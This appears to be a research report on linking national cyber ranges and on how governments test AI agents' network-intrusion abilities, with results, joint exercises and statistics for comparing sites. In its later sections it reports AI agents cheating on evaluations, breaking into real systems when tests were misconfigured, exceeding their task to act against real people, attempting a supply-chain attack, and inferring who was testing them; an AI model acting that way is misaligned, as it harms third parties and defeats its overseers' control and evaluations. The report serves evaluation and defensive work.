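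A shared scoring system can also reveal who a country's defenders are and how good they are. If the ranges that use ACTING's scoring system recorded trainees under their real names, its central platform could hold a list of people in each country's cyber units and the mistakes they make. Each range could replace the names with codes and store the key locally. This would help with both secrecy and data protection law, but the platform would still show, for example, that a country's team took 40 minutes to notice an intruder.

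To work out what protections a range needs, Takaronis and colleagues gave five language models the same description of a range's security goals, users and structure, then merged the 84 requirements the models produced into 27. Under these requirements, both sides of a link between ranges would have to prove their identity, and each platform would inspect the traffic and block anything that broke the agreed rules. Sending data out of the range would require approval from an authorised person and leave a permanent record.

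Five security experts then judged the 27 requirements. They rated them necessary in 98.5 percent of cases and feasible in 78.5 percent, but testable in only 44.4 percent. Testability matters most for a federation, because a government that can't test a partner's protections has to take them on trust. The 44.4 percent figure may overstate the difficulty of testing, since the experts judged short written requirements and better wording could make some of them testable. The researchers did not try the requirements on a working federation.

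### Who has to approve a link?

Governments generally require a security accreditation authority to approve a system before it handles classified information. Connecting that system to another normally needs approval too. Linking two countries' classified ranges would usually involve an authority in each country, so the two range managers can't decide by themselves. A range that handles NATO or EU classified information also has to meet that organisation's rules.

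Approval is especially difficult when the ranges are approved for different levels of secrecy. Suppose a military range approved for secret data is to be linked to a university range approved only for unclassified data. Equipment that lets traffic flow in only one direction would allow the university to send data to the military range without receiving any secrets. But an intrusion exercise needs traffic in both directions, because an attacker has to see how the target responds. The military authority would therefore have to let some data leave the secret range and be confident that nothing classified went with it. It would usually be simpler to run the whole exercise at one level, either by clearing the university's range and staff or by using a separate military range that holds no secrets.

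In 2013 the European Defence Agency hadn't settled whether cyber ranges needed security accreditation at all. This was one of eight security tasks it left open:

- follow existing national rules for the buildings that house ranges;
- exchange information about those rules;
- agree on minimum security requirements for ranges;
- set security requirements for links between ranges;
- set security requirements for instructors, trainees, other participants and range staff;
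- investigate whether ranges need accreditation;
- decide the security level of the project itself;
- investigate whether partners need non-disclosure agreements.

National rules came first on the list, and a common standard would not have replaced them, so a range could satisfy every partner in the federation and still break its own country's rules. The list also included possible vetting of trainees and instructors, which can take longer than setting up the network.

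The EDA's public accounts of the later work describe technical requirements and a governance model, but not a minimum security standard or a decision on accreditation. The ministries may have settled these privately, but CITADEL Range has started work on sharing classified exercises more than a decade after the list appeared, which suggests that at least part of the problem remains. Security approval explains the delay better than legal drafting does, because approval may be needed again whenever a range, its software or the exercise changes.

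### Who pays if an attack escapes?

The EDA's 2013 plan called for legal arrangements for linking ranges, but it did not specify how the partners should divide the cost of the damage if an attack escaped a range. For example, an attack by one country's red team on a target in another country's range could escape through a badly configured gateway and disable computers at a hospital in a third country. The hospital could blame the red team, the owner of the gateway or the organisers.

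Takaronis and colleagues say cloud companies also need assurance that attacks will stay within agreed boundaries. A range owner that rents servers might therefore have its ministry's permission and still break its contract with the cloud provider.

Liability gives range owners a good reason to be careful, but there is little public evidence that it has stopped a particular link. The organisers of the Helsinki exercise evidently found terms they could accept for one event. A permanent link is harder, because the owners would have to accept the risk for exercises that nobody has designed yet.

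### Money, staff and scarce range time

Money for building federations has become easier to find, as CITADEL Range's grant shows. Maintaining a finished federation is harder to fund, as ECHO's partners found, because the tunnels, accounts and software still need work after the grants end. CYNET says that promoting CYBERUNITY's solutions will make the benefits last beyond the project, though this doesn't fund the administrators a federation needs.

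Staff are probably scarcer than equipment. In 2013 the EDA expected skilled cyber defence operators to remain in short supply in the short to medium term. A federation needs some of the same people, even in months without an exercise. Nicodème adds that documentation is also a burden. If each owner alone understands and documents its part of the federation, one owner's outdated notes can make a fault hard for everyone to find.

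The evidence on range time is contradictory. In 2013 the EDA was worried about idle ranges, but PESCO's 2025 leaflet calls ranges "scarce". Both could be right if ranges are full before major exercises and idle at other times, or if demand has grown. The EDA's remedy was to check how much owners used their ranges. Those figures would have settled the question, but none are public. National priority is therefore a plausible obstacle, though there is little evidence for it.

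Security also makes spare machine time harder to lend. Nicodème points out that hardware reserved for the federation is much simpler to manage than hardware that also runs its owner's other work, because outsiders must not be able to reach or disturb that work. But reserving hardware weakens the economic case for federation, which rests on lending machines that would otherwise be idle. The thesis suggests running the federation's virtualisation software inside a virtual machine, so that the owner can limit how much hardware it uses. A security authority would still have to trust the separation between the federation's work and the owner's.

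Some countries may prefer to rely on their own ranges, which let them control the timetable and keep their secrets at home. *On the Use and Strategic Implications of Cyber Ranges* (2023) examines why states build sovereign ranges in addition to joint ones, using Lithuania, Norway, Slovenia, the Netherlands and the United States as examples. Lithuania and the Netherlands had helped write the 2013 staff target and then dropped out of the EDA's work. But Estonia and Finland also had facilities to offer and stayed in the project, so having a range doesn't by itself explain who left.

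### Rival projects and weak demand

NATO is the only rival initiative listed in the EDA's risk table. The timing is consistent with competition from NATO, which had a host for its range in 2014, three years before the EDA's project began. The departures from the EDA's project fit that explanation less well. Ireland left although it is outside NATO, and Estonia leads the PESCO federation although it hosts NATO's range. The Czech Republic and Greece also left but became observers in the PESCO federation, so leaving did not always mean losing interest.

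NATO may have had a larger effect on demand, because a ministry can train its staff on the range in Tallinn without a live link. While the countries already saw a link as a later goal in 2013, some wanted to use other countries' ranges to fill an immediate gap.

Weak demand for live links and difficult approval probably reinforce each other. If ministries had badly wanted the links and approval had been the only barrier, they would probably have repeated the Helsinki exercise regularly, with special permission each time. There is little public sign that they did. This is not conclusive, because armed forces don't announce every exercise, and slow approval can itself reduce demand. An organiser who expects to wait months for permission will design an exercise that doesn't need a link.

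### Which remedies would help?

A memorandum of understanding can settle costs, booking rules and confidentiality, and a good template would save each new pair of partners from starting again. But a memorandum can't create range time or replace a security authority's approval. The six signatures in 2018 were useful, but they are evidence that signing a memorandum is not enough to produce a permanent service.

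Unclassified scenarios would remove much of the approval problem. The partners could attack an invented company with publicly available tools, and universities could take part. But armed forces would lose the chance to practise on copies of their most sensitive systems, which is one of the main reasons to have a military range. The results could still be sensitive, because a ministry may not want others to know that its team failed to protect the company.

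Common accreditation would help a permanent federation more than approving each link separately. Eight ranges form 28 pairs, so they would need 56 approvals if an authority on each side had to approve every link. Under a common scheme, eight accreditations might be enough for routine exercises, provided that every country accepted the others' inspections. Mutual acceptance requires tests that all the authorities trust, which is a problem if experts consider fewer than half of the basic requirements testable.

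Neither CYBERUNITY's interoperability certificate nor CITADEL Range's accreditation rules would necessarily show that a range is safe to connect. CR14's NATO accreditation does concern security, but it covers only one host. Sharing a single range has the advantage that many countries can use it after one facility has passed inspection.

Exchanging scenario files instead of linking ranges live avoids the most obstacles. The range owners need no tunnel and no accounts for foreign users, and neither depends on free time on the other's range. Each country keeps its staff records and results at home. An attack that escapes can still cause damage, but which owner is responsible is much clearer. A security officer can also check a file before it leaves the country and remove a sensitive address or tool, which is much harder with live traffic.

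Scenario exchange doesn't let two teams defend connected systems together, and the receiving range has to be able to build the scenario. Countries without a range would still have to borrow one. A scenario file can also reveal a network design, so countries would still keep their most sensitive scenarios to themselves. But most countries want training more urgently than a larger joint network, and scenario exchange is probably the best place for them to start.

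## How do governments test AI agents for intrusion, and have they compared results?

Governments have tested how well AI agents can break into networks, but they have not linked their ranges to do so. Most published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from the leading AI companies, often before release. Other governments have run joint tests with AISI, but none appears to have published scores for the same agent on two countries' ranges. The site effect, which is the difference in scores caused by the range or the team running the test, therefore remains unmeasured.

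### Two ranges for a complete attack

AISI began testing models' cyber skills in 2023 with questions in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Even the hardest of these tasks test skills in isolation. A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore turned to cyber ranges. The American security firm SpecterOps designed and built the first ones, according to a testimonial from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

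"The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. It has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take programs apart to see how they work. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

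AISI's first results, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, cover seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model chose a command, read the output, and then chose the next command. Software ran the commands on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. When the record of an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, software condensed it. The attempt ended when the model finished the attack or used up its token budget, and the score was the number of attack steps completed.

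Nobody defended either network, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes the ranges easier to break into than a well-run company network. It also makes models easier to compare, because a defender who reacted differently in each attempt would add variation to the results.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of "The Last Ones", while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the agent. The best single attempt reached 22 steps. On "Cooling Tower", the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got beyond three.

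### What a step and a token are worth

The number of steps rose with the logarithm of the budget:

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of extra steps an agent gains from ten times as many tokens. In a later test, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens. Its b is therefore about 6, and each doubling of the token budget added a little under two steps. By simple extrapolation, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to finish the attack, but this estimate is rough because the steps are not equally hard.

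The steps in the attack would take a human expert very different amounts of time, according to AISI's estimates. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. That is an average of 16 minutes per step, compared with 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten, so the share of steps completed overstates the agent's progress. The human estimate is uncertain, and AISI later put the whole attack at 20 hours instead of 14.

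A fixed token budget gives every model the same amount of text to work with, but the cost of that text differs between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that wants to know what a poorly funded criminal could do might reasonably set the same spending limit for every model instead of the same token limit.

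When testers set a token budget, they also have to choose between comparability and realism. For its shorter tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows this understates what the new ones can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the newest models succeed too often to measure their progress on those tasks. Two governments comparing agents would need to use the same limit, even if neither thought it was the best one.

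### Complete attacks from April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

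The table gives results for "The Last Ones" with a budget of 100 million tokens. The figures for the leading US models and for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
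| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to separate models of similar ability. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is 7 to 65 percent. For 6 of 10, the interval is 26 to 88 percent. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at "The Last Ones". AISI's view that the newer one is stronger is based partly on its success on "Cooling Tower".

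The two versions could also make a comparison between governments misleading, because two institutes that tested "Claude Mythos Preview" a month apart might have tested different software under the same name.

By July, "The Last Ones" was becoming less useful for ranking the strongest models, because four publicly released closed models had solved it. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and said it planned to build some with monitoring, real-time responses to intrusions, and software that detects attacks on each machine.

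### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike "The Last Ones", the range has strong security controls and no planted way in.

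The company's network has three separate Active Directory systems, for corporate, management and research accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated protection runs on the machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agent began on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no company account. It had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI gave it this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

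OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

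Small samples are enough here because the difference is so large. It is less clear how to treat GPT-6 Astra's unfinished attempts. Leaving them out is fair if a technical fault stopped them, but would overstate the model's ability if they were just slow. Partners who wanted to compare scores would need a rule about this before they started.

The way AISI built the range affected its difficulty. A mistake in the router's configuration let agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected servers directly, without first breaking into the outer machines as AISI had intended. AISI also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. If a second country built Zero Energy from the same plans but configured the router correctly, it would have a harder range with the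 same name. The mistake probably doesn't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, assuming all three faced the same network.

Zero Energy only partly fulfils AISI's April plan. Automated software could block an attack, but no people or AI agents investigated alerts or responded to the intruder. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. These differences from most companies' networks could make an attack easier or harder. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

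The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." By contrast, twelve attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000. If building the range is the expensive part of the test, governments have a good reason to share one. But they would have to share it quickly, because security approval for a link between countries could take longer than the range stays useful.

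### What the range has to provide

Each attempt must start with the network and the agent in the same state. The router on Zero Energy shows why this matters for the network. For the agent, testers have to fix the exact version of the model, its tools, instructions and token budget, and whether its safeguards are on. An institute with access only to the public version of a model might record a low score because the model refused to attack, while another with special access found that it could carry out the attack.

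The range has to return to its starting state between attempts. In the invented North and South example, a leftover block spoiled the later attempts. Leftovers can also inflate a score, because the next agent can use an account or tool that an earlier one left behind.

Testers also need to run many copies of the range at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, but twelve attempts at the median length would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, if run one after another, so AISI almost certainly ran several in parallel. This is easy with virtual machines, but a range with one physical crane controller can run only one attempt at a time. Specialist equipment makes a linked exercise attractive for training, but it could therefore be a drawback in a test that needs ten or more attempts.

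The number of attempts needed depends on how much the results vary. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise. This reduces the computation needed, but two institutes that used it would have to agree on a stopping rule.

Testers need full logs because agents can get the same score for different reasons. AISI notes that when an agent stalls partway through an attack, testers cannot tell from the number of steps whether it lacked the technical skill for the next one or lost track of a long plan. Testers also use logs to catch agents that cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who score only the final result could count a shortcut as a successful intrusion, as when an agent on a commercial training lab found the published solutions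 online.

Isolating tests protects the outside world, and a lack of isolation has already caused harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

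AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. This is a difficult trade-off, since an agent that cannot look up documentation or download a tool is at an artificial disadvantage. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments, with support from the NCSC. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

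Attacks can escape from a range, and information about who runs it can leak in. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the history of the institute's research. An agent might behave differently if it knows it is being tested, and the clues it picks up might differ between sites.

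A federation would make isolation harder, because each owner would have to secure its own range's connections to the outside and also depend on the other owners' gateways. If AI agents can exploit a misconfigured router that their testers overlooked, the whole federation would probably be only as safe as its weakest gateway.

### Three joint exercises

Governments run common tests mainly through an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government offices, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. The third was its largest, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

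Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents rather than find the most capable models because, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, previous exercises had shown that small changes in method could have a large effect on the outcome. Australia's account, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also says that the aim was not to rank models.

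Three members, the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, ran the cyber tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) confirms the AI Office's part. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identifies the two openly released models only as Model E and Model F.

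The tests used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks rather than a cyber range. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that are generally easier. To make the set-ups consistent, the UK suggested code that translated each model's messages and commands into the standard format of Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. This modest form of interoperability is much easier to achieve for small self-contained tasks than for a network of 20 machines.

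The three institutes started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, tools for running shell commands and Python programs, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied different settings while keeping the rest constant. Between them they tried four other temperatures, a budget of 5 million tokens, two changes to the instructions, and removing either the shell tool or the Python tool.

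Most of these changes made little difference. The analysts fitted a statistical model that grouped tasks by benchmark and estimated how each setting affected the success rate. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In the runs used to compare instructions, for example, Model E with the standard instructions solved about 68 percent of Intercode tasks but only 11 percent of Cybench tasks. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, but higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate.

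Agents that lost the Python tool usually ran Python through the shell instead, because it was still installed on the machine. Their success rate fell only slightly, but on Intercode the change multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. On a test with a tight token budget, the same change could have sharply lowered their scores.

The finding about token budgets also became outdated quickly. Seah and colleagues estimated results under smaller limits by counting only the successes that had used fewer tokens than each limit. Both models gained little beyond 1 million tokens, and doubling Model E's budget from 2.5 to 5 million barely helped. On AISI's ranges, newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two results are compatible because extra tokens help more when attacks are longer and agents are more capable, but a limit chosen for the joint exercise would be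 far too low for a range. The report sensibly recommends testing the limit in advance with a comparable model.

### What differed between the sites?

The institutes deliberately varied different settings, dividing the work to make the best use of their staff and computing resources. This let them cover more settings, but they could not measure how the testing site itself affected the results. For example, if Australia raised the temperature, the UK removed a tool and Australia's scores were lower, the cause could be the temperature or something about Australia's computers. The analysts' statistical model has terms for the settings, the tasks and the AI models, but none for the institute that ran the test, and the report compares results by model and setting instead of by site.

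The exercise uncovered several possible reasons for sites to get different results. One was a pair of sampling settings that the common baseline did not specify. Model E's output could include any possible token, while Model F's tokens were drawn only from the 64 most likely at each step, with the least probable of those removed. Seah and colleagues suggest this is why a higher temperature affected Model E more. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still run a model with quite different sampling settings.

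Faults in the test environment also affected the results. On one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts, apparently because the test machine couldn't download a file that the analysts could open in a web browser. On another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 percent of Model E's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults may not have caused all these failures. But if one site had repaired the download and another had not, the first would have reported a more capable agent.

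Chance also affected the results. Model F passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. With one attempt per task, two sites with identical setups could have reported different results on about half the benchmark. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The logs showed that the models failed in different ways. On Cybench, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures, often after repeating a plan that had already failed. Model F more often gave up early, in about 40 percent of its failed attempts with the standard instructions. A tester who saw only the scores might have given both models a larger token budget, which would not have helped when Model F gave up early.

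The report also contains a mistake that shows why partners need to check one another's records. In its detailed analyses, Model E did worse at higher temperatures, but the report's summary and AISI's shorter account both attribute the decline to Model F. The detailed analyses are more likely to be right, because several separate ones show the same result.

### The United States and a test on a full range

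The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used software that CAISI had written for running Cybench. Separately, the United States and the UK agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the clearest case of two governments publishing a joint result from a full cyber range. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July, and the institutes published their first findings a week later. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is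 running code of its choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

This shows that two governments can agree on a method, a budget and a conclusion within days, at least when they already work closely together. It leaves open whether two ranges would produce the same results, because CAISI presents one set of scores, from a range that AISI had commissioned, and does not separate British results from American ones. In European defence ministries' terms, this was closer to sharing a range than to federating two.

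The wider network does not seem to have followed with its own range test. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue their work on good practice in evaluation, but AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no fourth joint exercise. In May, AISI agreed to collaborate with Australia's institute on evaluation and share research findings, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. Either relationship could lead to a common range test, but the governments involved have not announced one.

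American testing may also become harder for allies to see. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Keeping the tasks secret helps keep their solutions out of models' training data. But an ally that cannot see the tasks, settings or logs cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the agent or the test.

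## Could federated ranges give governments comparable results on AI intrusion?

Federated ranges could probably give governments comparable results, but mainly through exchanging test packages and records, which requires no live link. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed using Europe's range federations this way, so any judgement of how well it would work must rely on separate experience with ranges and with AI tests.

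### What would count as comparable?

Results from two sites are comparable if the same agent gets the same score at both, apart from chance variation, and if different agents rank in the same order at both. "The same agent" means the same model version with the same settings and safeguards.

Requiring two ranges to produce the same scores is stricter than requiring them to rank agents in the same order. If every agent scores the same on both ranges, the rankings must match too. But if one range is harder and lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the scores will differ even though the ranking is the same.

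Whether a government needs matching scores or only a ranking of models depends on what it wants to decide. A ranking is enough to tell whether a new model is a better intruder than the last one. But if several governments agree to restrict any model that completes an attack in at least half its attempts, they need matching scores, because otherwise the rule could apply to a model in one country but not in another.

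### Where a gap between two sites comes from

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

score = agent + site + agent-site interaction + chance

The agent term is the ability governments want to measure. The site term is whatever makes a range easier or harder for every agent, such as a misconfigured router. The interaction is an advantage or handicap that one agent has at a particular site and other agents don't. Chance is the variation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same range.

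Suppose two governments run three agents on a 32-step attack, enough times that chance hardly affects the results. Site B has a slow connection, which holds back agents that send many short commands but not agent Q, which writes a few long scripts.

| Average steps completed | Site A | Site B | Site B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Agent P | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Agent Q | 20 | 20 | 24 |

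The governments have agreed to run the reference agent at every range. It scores four steps lower at B, so they add four steps to every score from B. This makes P's scores match, but it creates a gap between Q's scores. Q scored 20 at both ranges, and the correction raises its score at B to 24.

The correction doesn't fix the ranking either. Agent P beats agent Q at site A but loses to it at site B. The correction adds the same number to both agents' scores at B, so Q stays ahead there. An ordinary site term also shifts both scores equally, so the reversal must come from an interaction between agent and site, or from chance.

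One reference agent isn't enough to correct for differences between sites. The gap between its scores at two sites combines the site difference with the reference agent's own interaction with each site, so correcting with that gap adds the reference agent's peculiarities to every other agent's scores. The correction also adds noise. If all the agents have the same number of runs, the corrected gap between two sites has a standard error about 40 percent larger than the uncorrected one.

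Governments would do better with several reference agents that work in different ways. If they all lose about four steps at site B, a four-step correction is reasonable. If one loses eight and another loses none, no single correction is safe, and the engineers should look for the cause.

Interactions of this kind are likely. In the third joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues needed a term for the interaction between model and temperature, because higher temperatures lowered one model's performance and made little difference to the other's. If one institute had used a higher temperature by mistake, the effect would have looked like an interaction between agent and site. Their statistical software, HiBayES, could in principle include terms for the site and for its interaction with each agent. With only three sites, though, it could give only a rough estimate of how much a fourth would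 differ.

### Choosing a reference agent

A reference agent has to stay the same for years, which rules out most closed models, since developers update and retire them. An open-weight model works better because every site can keep a copy of the same file and run it without asking the developer. The sites would still have to agree on the sampling settings and the software that runs the model.

EU agencies are evaluating Chinese open-weight AI models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the purpose is to learn what different technologies can and can't do. Neither source describes using the models to compare ranges.

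The reference agent also needs to score somewhere in the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model on AISI's hardened range Zero Energy, failed every test, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its failures helped show that the range was hard, but an agent that always fails would score zero on two ranges of very different difficulty, so it couldn't reveal a site effect. For "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 would be a better choice because it averaged 17 of 32 steps there.

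### Six successes at one site and three at the other

An agent can easily look twice as capable at one site as at another without any difference between the sites. It would look that way if it completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs at site A and 3 of 10 at site B, and AISI has recorded exactly these counts on a single range, from two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the site made no difference, every way of distributing the nine successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. There are 167,960 such ways, and in 62,120 of them the two sites differ by at least three successes. The probability is therefore 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37, so chance could easily explain the gap.

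The difference from six successes would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if site B recorded none, because even one success gives a p-value of 0.057.

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the sites are equivalent, because ten runs at each site is a very weak test. If the agent's true success rates were 60 percent at A and 30 percent at B, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about one time in eight. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 40 runs per site by the standard formula, or nearer 50 with Fisher's test, which is somewhat conservative.

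To test whether two ranges give comparable results, governments should agree beforehand on the largest gap in success rates they would tolerate, then test whether the true gap is smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because almost any pair of ranges could pass that test if each agent is run only a few times. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, showing that two ranges agree to within 20 percentage points takes about 110 runs on each range. Showing agreement to within 10 points takes about 430.

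Forty runs at each of two sites is affordable, at about $13,000 based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. One site's 40 runs would take 26 days one after another, or about three days with ten copies of the range. Showing that the sites agree to within 10 points would cost about $145,000, which is still small for a government but a lot to spend on every new model. It makes more sense to run this comparison once, when a site joins, with a cheap reference agent.

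Counting completed steps instead of complete attacks would also help, because each run would then give a score from 0 to 32 rather than a yes or no. If an agent's scores had a standard deviation of five steps, about 25 runs per site would be enough to detect a four-step difference between sites.

These numbers are compatible with the joint exercise, which averaged over 40 or 79 separate tasks and so gained little precision from running more than five attempts at each. A range is a single long task, so precision has to come from repeating it. Seah and colleagues warned that their confidence intervals remained wide after ten attempts, especially once they divided the results by setting.

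### Four ways to run a common test

| Design | What it holds constant | What can still differ | What it exposes | What it could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All governments use one range remotely | Network, defences, resets, scoring | Each team's agent set-up and connection | Partners' agents to the host, and the solution to partners | NATO's range in Tallinn, AISI's ranges |
| Governments link their ranges live | One combined target | Delay and faults on the link | Both networks, the traffic and the tools | ECHO's and ACTING's tunnels and booking software |
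| Each site runs the same package | Scenario, machine images, agent settings, scoring rules | Hardware, delay, operators | The whole scenario, to every partner | EDL-FG, Inspect, the joint exercise's baseline |
| One government tests and others inspect the records | Everything, because there is only one test | The inspectors' judgement | Detailed logs of successful attacks | The joint exercise's division of analysis |

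Sharing one range is the quickest way for governments to get a common score. If the agents run on the host's machines, they all have the same delay, and there are no differences between sites to account for. If two governments still get different results for the same agent, the gap must come from chance or from how their teams set the agent up, so a shared range is a good way to check the teams.

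When governments share a range, the host's mistakes affect everyone's results. If five governments had tested models on Zero Energy, the router error would have affected all five results equally, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A shared range also measures performance on only one network, so it can't show whether an agent that defeats a British company network would also defeat a German one.

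**A live link** is the least suitable design because it creates one larger target and produces only one score, when the comparison needs two. It only makes sense if part of the target can't be copied or moved, such as a physical satellite ground station. There would usually be only one copy of that equipment, so 40 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace would occupy both ranges for almost a month. Faults in the link would also affect the results, and the owners would have to approve a connection that carries live attacks by an AI agent.

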